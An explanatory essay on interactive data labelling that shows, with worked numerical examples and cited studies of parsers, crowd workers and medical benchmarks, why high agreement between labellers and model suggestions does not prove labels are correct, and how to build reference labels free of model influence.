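# Measuring whether people are influenced by a model or independently correct in interactive labelling

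## How interactive labelling works and where influence enters

Interactive labelling is a method of preparing data for machine learning in which a model proposes a label for each item, a person accepts or changes it, and the model learns from the result. A label is the category assigned to an item, such as "spam" for an email or "tumour" for part of a scan. Models that sort items into categories usually need a great many labelled examples to learn from. Sager, Janiesch and Zschech (2021), in *A survey of image labelling for computer vision applications*, give an estimate of 19 years for one person to label ImageNet, the largest image dataset then available. Common annotation tools now offer model suggestions to shorten this work. Research on how these suggestions affect people has lagged behind. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, reports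 that there is still little controlled evidence in that field on anything beyond speed.

When labellers leave most suggestions unchanged, this is good evidence of the model's accuracy only if they judged the items for themselves. The stored labels are not enough to determine whether they did.

The suggestion for an item is the label the model proposes, whether or not anyone sees it. A person's label is unaided if they have not seen the suggestion for that item, and assisted if they have seen it or have it on the screen. The agreement rate is the share of items on which the person's label matches the suggestion.

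### One item through the loop

*ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014) describes a Microsoft Research system that contains every part of the process. A single user wants a classifier that finds book reviews among millions of web pages. With no model at the start, the user searches for a few pages that are book reviews and a few that are not, and labels them by hand. The system trains a first model on these. It then shows each page with the model's most likely label already filled in, and the user corrects only the labels that are wrong. After enough new labels, the system trains a new model, scores the unlabelled pages again and picks the next ones to show. It favours pages on which the current model is more likely to be mistaken, a strategy called active learning.

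Suppose the next page reviews a special issue of a literary magazine that the publisher also sells as a paperback. The model suggests "book review", and the user submits the label unchanged. The system stores "book review" as the user's label and trains the next model on it. Similar pages then get higher scores, and a different set of pages comes up for labelling.

Influence most obviously enters when the suggestion appears. *OneLabeler* (2022), a study of how labelling tools are built, describes tentative labels as changing the work from creating labels to verifying and correcting them. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) draws on psychological work to describe this as a two-step decision, in which the person first decides whether the suggested label is correct and considers the other labels only if it is not.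 The person can therefore accept a defensible label at the first step that they would not have picked from an open list.

The model can also influence users gradually, by changing their idea of what counts as a book review as they see more of its output. Simard and colleagues consider this a benefit, because people often start with a vague definition and sharpen it by looking at the model's mistakes. The agreement rate also depends on which pages the system selects. If it picks pages it predicts the model will get wrong, the rate doesn't represent pages in general and can fall while the model improves.

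Many projects have no such loop. In one-off review, a model labels everything in advance and people check the results. In a controlled version of this, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 participants check carbon dioxide figures supposedly extracted by AI from tables in company reports. The researchers fixed the suggestions beforehand. This makes one-off review easier to study, because everyone sees the same suggestions and later ones cannot drift towards the judgements of the person checking them. The separation is often temporary, though, because reviewed labels are commonly used to train a later model. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), a study of suggestions to domain experts, raises the concern that substandard labels accepted by users could feed back into the model.

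### Three ways to agree

The log for the magazine page records that the model suggested "book review" and the labeller submitted the same label. At least three different sequences of events could have produced that entry.

In the first history, the labeller read the page, noticed the paperback edition and chose "book review", as they would have done on a blank form. If the project's rules count paperback magazines as books, the labeller and the model were both right; if not, they made the same mistake independently. In the second, the labeller would have chosen "not a book review" on a blank form, but accepted the suggestion after seeing it. In the third, the labeller had been marking magazine reviews as book reviews for two weeks and the model had trained on those labels, so its suggestion reproduced the labeller's own rule.

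| History | Label the person would have given unaided | What the model learned the suggestion from | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements coincide | book review | other people's labels | suggested: book review; submitted: book review |
| Person follows the model | not a book review | other people's labels | suggested: book review; submitted: book review |
| Model returns the person's habit | book review | the person's own earlier labels | suggested: book review; submitted: book review |

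The third history is easy to overlook because the suggestion had no effect. The person did judge the page, but the model's suggestion is largely a copy of their own judgement, so the match adds little evidence that the label is correct.

All three have some support from real studies. The clearest example of separate judgements comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm produced a bail recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random selection of them. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where it was shown and 69.9% of cases where it was not, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the judge seeing the recommendation.

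Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found almost the reverse. Crowd workers marked the themes in quotations from community conversations about health and vaccines, with five people to each quotation. When they worked unaided, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had proposed. When other workers saw GPT-4's proposals, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the interface presented them. The two studies measure overlap differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But agreement was fairly high in both when people saw the model's proposals, and a reader could not tell from those figures alone that the model had barely influenced the one judge in the other study and had strongly influenced the crowd workers in this one.

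The evidence for the third history is more mixed. In the German study, Beck, Lee and colleagues had 21 students label tweets by their attitude to Covid-19 measures. Seven students received no suggestions, seven received suggestions from a fixed model, and seven received them from a personal model that, in the second round, retrained on the student's own labels after every ten tweets. After 40 of a student's labels, every personal model differed from the fixed one on at least ten suggestions, and the models of students who made more corrections moved further from it. The models therefore adapted to individuals, but the average acceptance rate in that group hardly changed, from 68% in the first round to 69% in the second, compared with 73% and 72% with the fixed model. Each student added at most 70 new labels, so the study is limited evidence of what months of use would do.

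In some tools, a user's habits have much more influence on the model. In *Interactive user interface based on Convolutional Auto-encoders for annotating CT-scans* (2019), each user's model started untrained and learned only from that user's labels. Users marked on average 12% of the first stack of scans by hand and the software filled in the rest, so a user who approved the result was mostly approving predictions based on their own marks. Models can also pick up traces of individual annotators in shared data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), a language model could often identify which crowd worker had produced an example, and knowing the worker's identity helped with the task. However, those workers wrote text, which reveals more about a person than a choice between two labels does.

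### Influence as a comparison between two labels

Separating the first history from the second depends on what the person would have done without the suggestion. For one labeller, one page and one moment, let L(1) be the label they give with the suggestion in view and L(0) the label they would give without it. Influence is the difference between L(1) and L(0). Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same notation for the judge's decisions. It comes from the potential-outcomes framework in statistics, which defines the effect of a treatment by comparing what happens with it and what would have happened without it.

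Under this definition, a labeller can follow the model without being influenced by it. If they submit the suggestion "book review" without reading the page, but would have chosen that label anyway, L(1) equals L(0) and the influence on that page is zero. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, make a similar distinction. They describe a decision by what the person would choose without a recommendation and whether they would adopt any recommendation they were given. They also assume that a recommendation never causes someone to reject an option they would otherwise have chosen. This is probably true of most labellers, but a suspicious one might reject a correct suggestion because it came from a machine.

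"Without the suggestion" can mean two things. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish the choice a person makes when an installed system stays silent on a case from the choice they would make if there were no system at all. A labeller who has watched the model accept magazine reviews all week may also accept them on a blank form. Comparing L(1) with the label on that form measures the effect of one suggestion, but not the effect of what the labeller had already learned from the model.

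The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe L(1) and L(0) cleanly for the same person and page, because whichever answer comes first affects the second. Labellers can't forget a suggestion they have already seen, and if they answer unaided first, they may want to defend that answer. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports that people who could revise an earlier choice looked longer at the option they had already picked and tended to keep it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled which evidence people saw, so how an interface offers a second look may matter a good deal.

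Waiting between the two answers helps but has drawbacks. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends at least four weeks between sessions in which clinicians read the same images. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) cites one experiment in which 50 days were enough to remove conscious memory of the images. But the *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* warns that people may remember difficult cases for a long time, and that their diagnostic criteria may change over a long gap. Difficult cases also leave the most room for a suggestion to sway someone. Researchers therefore usually settle for comparing averages across groups of people or items, which can show that suggestions changed labels but not which ones.

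### Anchoring, automation bias and good advice

Anchoring and automation bias are different, though both terms are common in this literature and writers sometimes use them interchangeably. Anchoring occurs when a value that a person sees first influences their later judgement. The value need not come from a machine, and the person may be thinking hard. For example, a labeller who reads the whole magazine page looking for reasons why it might be a book review is anchored. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice and overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag. In labelling, the second form would occur when a reader does not look for a tumour that the model left unmarked.

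Both can produce the same wrong label, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the person worked. Schroeder and colleagues showed some workers "Suggested tags" and others "Suggested tags from AI", and overlap with the model was high in both groups. Trust in AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although workers in the first group may have guessed where the tags came from. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that effort and attitude also matter. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, while people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

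Neither term covers everyone who changes their mind. A labeller who sees "book review", goes back to the page, finds the paperback's details and switches has been influenced, but has also done the job properly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) makes a similar distinction between doctors who form a view first and treat the system's output as further evidence, and those who settle disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez describes these as two ends of a scale and says the proposal still needs testing.

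Influence can improve labels. On tweets that experts had already labelled, the German students were right 71% of the time without suggestions and 91% of the time with suggestions from the fixed model. The gain might be smaller on new tweets, because the model's suggestions matched the experts on 97% of the test tweets, but it had reached only 68% accuracy on tweets held out of training. The difference is probably because the test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to build the model.

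### A running example

A simplified example illustrates these distinctions with numbers. Labellers sort web pages into "book review" and "not a book review". The model's suggestion is right on 85% of pages, and people working unaided are right on 70%. "Right" means matching the reference label, which the project treats as correct for scoring.

The adoption rate, r, is the probability that a labeller takes the suggestion on a page without using their own judgement. Otherwise, they give the label they would have given unaided. This simplification leaves out cases in between, such as when a suggestion sways a labeller who is unsure. Because there are only two possible labels, the model and the labeller give the same answer whenever both are wrong.

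In this project the model is more accurate than the people, so a labeller who cannot tell good suggestions from bad would get more pages right by accepting all of them. The labels would improve, but they would no longer provide an independent check on the model. As a starting point, the example also assumes that labellers' unaided mistakes are independent of the model's. In practice, both tend to make mistakes on the hard pages.

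## Why a high agreement rate does not show that labels are right

In the running example, the model's accuracy (m), the labeller's unaided accuracy (h) and the adoption rate (r) determine how often a labeller's final label matches the model's suggestion. A formula that combines them shows that very different projects can have the same agreement rate.

On pages where the labeller uses their own judgement, they match the model if both are right or both are wrong. In this example, the labeller's mistakes are independent of the model's, so both are right with probability hm and both are wrong with probability (1 − h)(1 − m). The probability of a match on these pages is therefore hm + (1 − h)(1 − m), which is 0.64 when m is 0.85 and h is 0.70.

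On the remaining pages, a share r of the total, the labeller adopts the suggestion and matches it every time. The agreement rate, A, is therefore:

A = r + (1 − r)[hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

The accuracy of the final labels, F, is simpler. Adopted labels are right as often as the model is, and the rest are right as often as the unaided labeller:

F = rm + (1 − r)h

The formula for F does not change with more than two labels, but a labeller and a model can then make different mistakes, so they agree less often when both are wrong.

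### Two projects with the same agreement rate

Suppose the specialists on an expert project are right on 95.7% of pages and judge every page for themselves, so r is 0. They agree with the model on 82% of pages (0.957 × 0.85 + 0.043 × 0.15). A crowd project uses the same model, but its labellers are right on only 70% of pages unaided and adopt the model's suggestion on half of all pages. They also agree with the model on 82% of pages (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64).

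| | Expert project | Crowd project |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy (m) | 85% | 85% |
| Unaided accuracy (h) | 95.7% | 70% |
| Adoption rate (r) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agreement rate (A) | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy of final labels (F) | 95.7% | 77.5% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that are right | 99% | 88% |
| Share of changed labels that are right | 80% | 29% |

The crowd project has more than five times as many wrong labels as the expert project. The difference in the last row is perhaps more surprising. Labellers in both projects change the suggestion on 18% of pages, but this does not show that they check carefully. In the expert project, most of those changes fix a mistake. In the crowd project, labellers fix the model's mistake on about 5% of all pages and replace a correct suggestion with a wrong label on about 13%.

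So even a manager who knows both the agreement rate and the model's accuracy can't work out the accuracy of the labels. This holds without the assumptions about adoption or independent mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, the model is right on 85% of pages, and the labeller agrees with it on 82%. The final labels could be right on anything from 67% to 97% of pages. They are right on 97% if the labeller overrules the model on all 15% of pages where it is wrong and on another 3% where it is right. They are right on 67% if the labeller accepts all of the model's mistakes and overrules it only on pages where it is right.

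Shared mistakes on hard pages can also raise agreement, even when the model has no influence on the labellers. Suppose labellers with 70% accuracy never look at the suggestions, but they and the model are both wrong on 13.5% of pages, rather than the 4.5% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement is again 82%, but only 70% of the labels are right.

A rising agreement rate is also ambiguous, because accuracy may be rising or falling. If the specialists in the expert project grow tired and start adopting half of the suggestions, agreement rises from 82% to 91% while the accuracy of their labels falls from 95.7% to about 90%. If only agreement were tracked, the model would appear to be improving. In the crowd project, more adoption would raise both agreement and accuracy, because the model is more accurate than the labellers.

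### Agreement between labellers

Many projects give the same items to several people and compare their labels. Artstein (2017) explains why in *Inter-annotator Agreement*. Researchers usually have no answer key, so they test whether different people following the same written guidelines produce the same labels. Labels can't be trusted if people disagree on them, but agreement shows only that the process is reliable, which is necessary for correct labels and does not guarantee them. Artstein adds that the annotators must work independently, so that any agreement comes from a shared understanding of the guidelines.

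A shared suggestion breaks that condition. Two people who have never spoken to each other can still give the same label because they both accepted it from the same model.

Two labellers who are each right on 70% of pages unaided, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 58% of pages, with both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. Suppose both now see suggestions from a model that is right on only 60% of pages, and each adopts half of them, independently of the other. On a quarter of pages both adopt the suggestion, so they always agree. On half of the pages only one adopts it, and they agree 54% of the time. On the remaining quarter neither adopts it, and they agree 58% of the time. Overall agreement rises from 58% to 66.5%, while the accuracy of their labels falls from 70% to 65%.

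Schroeder and colleagues found a large effect of this kind among their crowd workers. Without suggestions, all five workers chose 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for a quotation. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's proposals in advance, all five chose 38%. The researchers point out that anyone who treats such agreement as a sign of quality must be confident that the model understands the categories better than the workers do. Their test of the model had the same weakness, since GPT-4's scores rose sharply when they used the assisted labels as the answer key.

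Another common check is whether people agree with the model more than they agree with one another. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used a language model to annotate 626 traces, and three experts reviewed 25 of them to validate the method. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with the language model 95.7% of the time. These rates are encouraging if the experts chose their labels without seeing the model's, but influence could produce the same pattern if they were checking the model's labels. In the example of the poor model, each labeller agrees with the model on 77% of pages and with the other labeller on 66.5%, although the model is less accurate than either of them working unaided.

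Combining people's labels by majority vote does not show that the labels are right. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with individual human coders and with the coders' majority label, using the same texts and model outputs. Agreement with the majority label was higher by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. According to the paper, this need not mean greater accuracy, because a majority can override a minority reading that is also defensible. If every voter has seen the same suggestion from the model, a majority vote can also make the model's mistake look like a consensus.

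### Why kappa does not help

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, instead of the raw percentage. Chance agreement can be high when one label is much more common than the others. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of utterances, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

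The formula is:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Here Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two people agree on 70 of 100 utterances. One labels 30% of them as statements and the other labels 40%. By chance they would both choose "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 of utterances and both choose the other label on 0.7 × 0.6. Ae is therefore 0.54, and kappa is about 0.35.

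The calculation of Ae uses only how often each person gives each label. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) notes that it also assumes the two people's labels are statistically independent, apart from any real agreement about the items. Kappa therefore removes the agreement that two people would reach if they labelled without looking at the items. But a model's suggestions vary from item to item. If two labellers both mark a page as a book review because the model suggested it, kappa counts their match the same way as a match between two people who read the page.

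Suppose half of the pages are book reviews and mistakes are equally common in both directions. Labellers and models then use each label half of the time, so Ae is 0.5, and kappa between labeller and model is 0.64 in both the expert and crowd projects. For the two labellers with the poor model, kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.33 as their accuracy falls. If they accepted every suggestion, kappa would reach 1, but their labels would be right on 60% of pages.

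Other chance-corrected measures, such as Krippendorff's alpha, have the same limitation because they also estimate chance agreement from the overall frequency of labels. Artstein and Poesio warn that good agreement cannot ensure validity even when people work independently, since two observers can share a prejudice. If both observers see the same suggestion, they can also share its errors.

### Parsers scored on their own corrected output

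Research on grammar provided an early experimental demonstration of the problem. A dependency parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation between them. In "she reads books", "books" depends on "reads" as its object. The standard measure of a parser's accuracy is the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which it gets both the head and the relation right. Researchers have often produced the reference labels for this score by having people correct a parser's output.

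In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested how this affects the score. They produced three sets of reference labels for 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one person labelled every word from scratch and a second corrected those labels. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. Five students with months of experience in the task did this work, and their roles changed at random from sentence to sentence. Those making corrections did not know whether the labels came from a person or a parser.

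The researchers then scored each parser's original output against each set. That output stayed the same, so only the reference labels could change the scores.

| Reference labels | Turbo's labelled attachment score | RBG's labelled attachment score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, corrected by a second person | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4 | 87.9 |

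The parsers scored almost the same on the human-made labels. Turbo led by more than four points on the labels that began as Turbo's output, and RBG led by more than three on those that began as RBG's output. A researcher choosing between them would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which parser had produced the first draft of the reference labels.

Each parser scored highest on the labels made by correcting its own output, most likely because people left some of the parser's choices in place when they would have chosen something else on a blank form. If the corrected labels were better than the human-made ones, that might explain why both parsers scored higher on both corrected sets, but it would not easily explain why each did best on its own.

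Berzak and colleagues also checked whether the labels had become worse. Where the sets differed on a sentence, the fifth student, who had not worked on it, ranked the alternatives without knowing their source. Students in this role preferred the human-made label to the one from Turbo's corrected output in 64% of disagreements about a word's head and 62% of those about its relation. For RBG the figures were 61% and 58%.

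The loss of quality was nevertheless smaller than the gain in Turbo's score. The human-made and Turbo-based sets disagreed about the head of 444 words out of nearly 7,000. If the judges' preferences were all correct, the Turbo-based set was about two percentage points less accurate on heads than the human-made set. Turbo's score for finding heads was 4.6 points higher on the Turbo-based set than on the human-made one.

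Most of the damage was in choices that only one parser had made. When a person had accepted a Turbo choice that differed from both RBG's output and the human-made label, judges preferred the human-made label in about 80% of cases. When both parsers had made the same choice, judges showed no clear preference on relations or parts of speech, choosing the human-made label in about 52% of cases for each. They still preferred the human-made label on heads, but only in 58% of cases. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people could review the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. This seems a sensible way to save time, but the result for heads shows that agreement between parsers doesn't guarantee that a label is right.

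The parsers did not influence the human-made labels, but the second person saw the first person's work and may have anchored on it. The labels can therefore be used to compare the parsers' scores, but they are an imperfect standard of quality.

In *Dependency parsing of learner English*, Huang, Murakami and colleagues followed this up with 1,000 sentences and seven parser settings. Annotators first corrected the output of one version of the Stanford parser. Scored against the corrected labels, that parser came first, with a labelled attachment score of 88.0. The annotators then rechecked every word on which any other parser had disagreed with it. Its score then fell to 86.1, and it dropped to fifth place.

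The review also found mistakes the annotators had missed. It found hardly anything to correct where they had changed the Stanford parser's label, but where they had accepted it and another parser disagreed, it corrected 16% of the part-of-speech labels and 12% of the heads. Unlike the labellers in the crowd project, these annotators made good corrections, but they didn't make enough of them. Checking only the labels they had changed would have made their work look much more accurate than it was. The review may have missed some mistakes too, because it covered only words on which the parsers disagreed, and the annotators could see the alternatives.

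### When correcting suggestions gives better labels

The practice of correcting a program's output owes much to an experiment that favoured it. *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990) reports the experiment, from when researchers at the University of Pennsylvania were starting work on the Penn Treebank, a collection of millions of words of English labelled for grammar. Four people with graduate training in linguistics labelled the part of speech of every word in four texts by hand, then corrected a program's labels on four other texts.

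Correcting took about half as long as labelling by hand, and disagreement between annotators fell from 7.2% of words to 4.1%. The researchers did not take this as proof of accuracy, so they also compared the labels with a benchmark and found that the error rate had fallen from 5.4% to 4.0%. In their 1993 account of the larger project, Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz repeat that the validity of labels cannot be judged from their consistency.

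This result can't come from adoption alone. In the formula for F, the accuracy of the final labels lies between the model's accuracy and the unaided person's. The Penn program disagreed with the benchmark on 7.8% of words in the texts that people corrected, more than the 5.4% error rate of people working by hand. Simply accepting some of its labels should therefore have made the final labels worse than hand labelling. If the improvement was real, the annotators must have caught many of the program's mistakes and kept its correct labels in places where they would have made mistakes by hand.

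The design leaves some doubt about the size of the improvement. Everyone labelled by hand first, so they had more practice by the time they made corrections. The two methods also used different texts, and the ones for correction may have been easier. The program's labels differed from the benchmark on 9.6% of words in the hand-labelled texts and 7.8% in the others, a gap larger than the whole improvement in the annotators' error rate. Measured against the program's errors on the same texts, the two methods were fairly close, with 49% fewer errors after correction and 44% fewer with hand labelling.

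The Penn researchers' findings and those of Berzak and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. The Penn researchers compared corrected output with the work of one person labelling by hand, while Berzak and colleagues compared it with human labels that a second person had checked. A program's output corrected by one person could be better than one person's unaided work and worse than the work of two people. The tasks also differed, and a word's part of speech is usually easier to check than its place in the sentence's structure.

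A later study, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), dealt with several of the weaknesses in the Penn design. Four annotators labelled the grammar of Czech sentences, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a parser's output. Each text was labelled with both methods, but no annotator labelled the same text twice. Without other help, annotators chose the right head for 96.5% of words with either method. They got both the head and the relation right for 95.0% of words when correcting and 94.5% when starting from scratch, a difference within the margin of error. Across all the conditions, labelling from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting.

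Agreement between annotators did rise in the same condition, with kappa for the relations going from 0.96 to 0.99 when people corrected the parser's output. Mikulová and colleagues attribute this to the parser's influence on the annotators, and recommend correction because it saves time without reducing quality. The evidence for unchanged quality is good but not conclusive, because the team built its reference labels by comparing all four versions of each text, two of which had started from the parser's output, and resolving the differences. Even on the most favourable reading, the rise in kappa came with no measurable gain in accuracy.

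## Choosing what to score labels against

A project can tell whether a model or a labeller is right only by comparing their labels with reference labels. The comparison is misleading if the model helped to make the reference labels, as happened with GPT-4 and the parsers in the previous section. Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests, and they have names for its two main forms.

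### The parallel in medical testing

A study of a medical test compares the test's results with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the condition. The test being studied is called the index test.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two ways in which the index test can affect the reference standard. One is review bias, which can arise when the person interpreting the reference standard knows the index test's result, since a positive result may lead them to search harder for disease. The article's example is a study comparing Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, which gave no indication that the people reading the venograms were unaware of the ultrasound results.

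Incorporation bias occurs when the index test is part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study on whether a hand X-ray predicts which broken fingers will need surgery. The reference standard is whether the patient had surgery. But surgeons look at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate, so the X-ray will seem more accurate than it is.

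When a project tests a labelling model, the model's suggestion is the index test. Review bias can occur if annotators see the suggestion while making the reference label. Incorporation bias occurs if the reference label is made by correcting the model's output or by taking a majority vote that includes it.

Reviewers of medical studies check for these faults with a tool called QUADAS. Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (2022) recommends the second version, which covers the reference standard as one of four areas, and the University of Bristol now provides a third. An evaluation of the original tool may have had a mild form of the problem. In *Evaluation of QUADAS*, by Whiting, Weswood and colleagues (2006), three reviewers rated 30 studies and matched the final consensus on 85% to 91% of ratings. If the consensus drew on the reviewers' own ratings, as seems likely, some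 of that agreement was built in. The same happens when a project scores annotators against a majority that includes their own votes.

### Accurate reference labels can still mislead

Suppose labellers from the running example make the reference labels. Working unaided, each labeller is right on 70% of pages, and their mistakes are independent of one another's and of the model's. The model is right on 85% of pages.

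| How people made the reference labels | Accuracy of the reference labels | Model's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller, suggestions hidden | 70% | 64% |
| Majority of three, suggestions hidden | 78% | 70% |
| Majority of five, suggestions hidden | 84% | 74% |
| Majority of three, each adopting half of the suggestions | 84% | 91% |

The last two sets of labels are equally accurate, but scoring against the set made with suggestions hidden understates the model's accuracy by 11 points, because a mistake in those labels usually makes a correct suggestion look wrong. Scoring against the set made with suggestions visible overstates the model's accuracy by 6 points, because many of the mistakes in those labels repeat the model's, with the majority confirming 72% of its wrong suggestions.

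A project can correct for independent mistakes if it knows how accurate its reference labels are. With two possible labels, reference accuracy *a* and measured score *s*, the model's true accuracy is:

m = (s + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

The formula gives the right answer, 85%, when the reference is the majority vote of three labellers who didn't see the suggestions. When the labellers did see them, it gives an impossible 110%, because it assumes an independence that their votes lack. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of studies whose reference standard may have included the sign under test, similarly concludes that no statistical adjustment across studies can restore the missing independence.

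### Keeping the model out

The safest procedure is to choose the items at random, hide the model's suggestions and anything that might reveal them, and have several people label every item separately. They then settle their disagreements and lock the labels before anyone compares them with the model's output. This order matters because if the team reopens only the items on which the model and the reference labels differ, any change to a binary label will raise the model's score.

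*From Pre-labeling to Production* (Ferreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) describes a public-sector project that made this check late. Brasil Participativo is a government platform on which Brazilians propose policies. A language model, Gemma 3, sorted 10,186 proposals into 36 categories in about 95 minutes, and the team used its labels as a working reference for roughly six months. Three experts then independently labelled 200 of the proposals, with the model's labels hidden and automated tools forbidden.

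At least two of the three experts agreed on 159 of the 200 proposals, and the model matched their label on 50.3% of these. The team left out the other 41, which had no majority. Depending on how those were settled, the model's score on all 200 could be anywhere from 40% to 60.5%. The majority labels also largely reflected the views of two experts, who agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.81). The third expert agreed with them much less (0.34 and 0.32). A discussion among the three might have shown whether the third expert was making mistakes or reading the categories differently.

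The project's best classifier scored 67% in a simulation of live use, on a test file of 2,000 proposals that Gemma had apparently labelled. If Gemma did label them, the score mostly measures how well the classifier reproduces Gemma's labels.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the reference labels in MedCalc-Bench twice, once showing the auditing model the labels and once hiding them. MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes, and its labels were based on facts that GPT-4 had extracted. In the first audit, five copies of the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro saw each label and how it had been derived. For 26.6% of the labels, at least four of the five copies flagged a likely error. In the second audit, copies of the same model saw only the notes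 and the question and calculated the scores themselves. Their results implied that 27.3% of the original labels were wrong or had no computable answer.

Ye and colleagues describe the similar rates as a sanity check, not direct validation. The similarity is weak evidence that seeing the old labels had no effect, since the two audits could have flagged different items. The second audit also reached no firm answer on 160 of the 1,047 items, and the 27.3% rate counts none of these as errors. Among the items it settled, the rate was 32%. Both audits used the same model, so they could make the same mistakes, and neither shows how people would respond to seeing a label.

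The stronger evidence came from three physicians, who recalculated 50 of the most disputed scores without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new labels in 37 cases and the original labels in 10. The original labels were probably much more accurate on the rest of the benchmark, because the team had picked these cases for their disagreement. But no physician recalculated a sample of the items on which the old and new labels agreed, so mistakes common to both could remain. Only one physician recalculated each case, so the results don't show how often physicians would disagree with each other.

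Recent language models scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original labels than against the revised ones. But most of the revised labels still came from Gemini, so part of the difference could reflect labelling patterns that those models share with it.

### Annotators who use a model without saying so

Hiding the suggestion achieves little if annotators paste the item into a chatbot. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the model under test, using it has the same effect as seeing the suggestion. Chatbot use can also conceal influence by raising the unaided group's agreement with the model. In the running example, labellers who adopt half of the suggestions agree with the model on 82% of pages, and unaided labellers agree on 64%. If a fifth of the supposedly unaided labels came from a copy of the model, unaided agreement would rise to 71% and the gap would shrink from 18 points to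 11.

Such use can leave little trace. For example, in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built ARGUS, a language-model tool that rates how well a paper supports the assumptions behind its causal claims. They tested it on general economics papers, although it is intended for climate policy. In the version sent to reviewers, they wrote that two annotators had produced the reference labels, with a round to settle disagreements. They later explained that no record supported this description, and that the first author remembered two people producing the labels with a language model's help.

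Two outsiders provided new ratings to replace the labels, reading five papers and rating 11 aspects of each. Both signed statements that they had used no AI tools, seen no ARGUS output and not conferred before returning their ratings. They then resolved their 13 disagreements between themselves. The old labels matched the agreed ratings in only 31 of 55 cases, and were less severe in 23 of the other 24.

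ARGUS's 33 completed ratings matched five of the old labels and eight of the new ones, so the language model's help had not made the old labels more like ARGUS's ratings. Undisclosed use of a language model therefore doesn't always raise the score of the model under test, because another model can add different mistakes to the labels.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the annotators for supporting quotations and checked these against the papers. About 90% appeared word for word. This helps confirm that the evidence exists, but annotators could have used a chatbot to find the quotations. Supervised sessions would protect better against this but cost more. Even good procedure does not guarantee an informative test. The new annotators rated 46 of the 55 items "medium", so a tool that always answered "medium" would have matched them on 26 of the 33 ratings, far more than ARGUS did.

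### Tasks without a single right answer

For some tasks, such as deciding whether a joke is offensive, careful people will disagree however clear the instructions are. Influence can still be measured by comparing the labels people give with and without a model's suggestion, which doesn't require a correct label. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a joke offensive when they work unaided, and 80 of another 100 call it offensive after seeing the suggestion "offensive". If the groups are comparable, the suggestion raised the share by about 20 percentage points, though this doesn't show that anyone gave a wrong answer.

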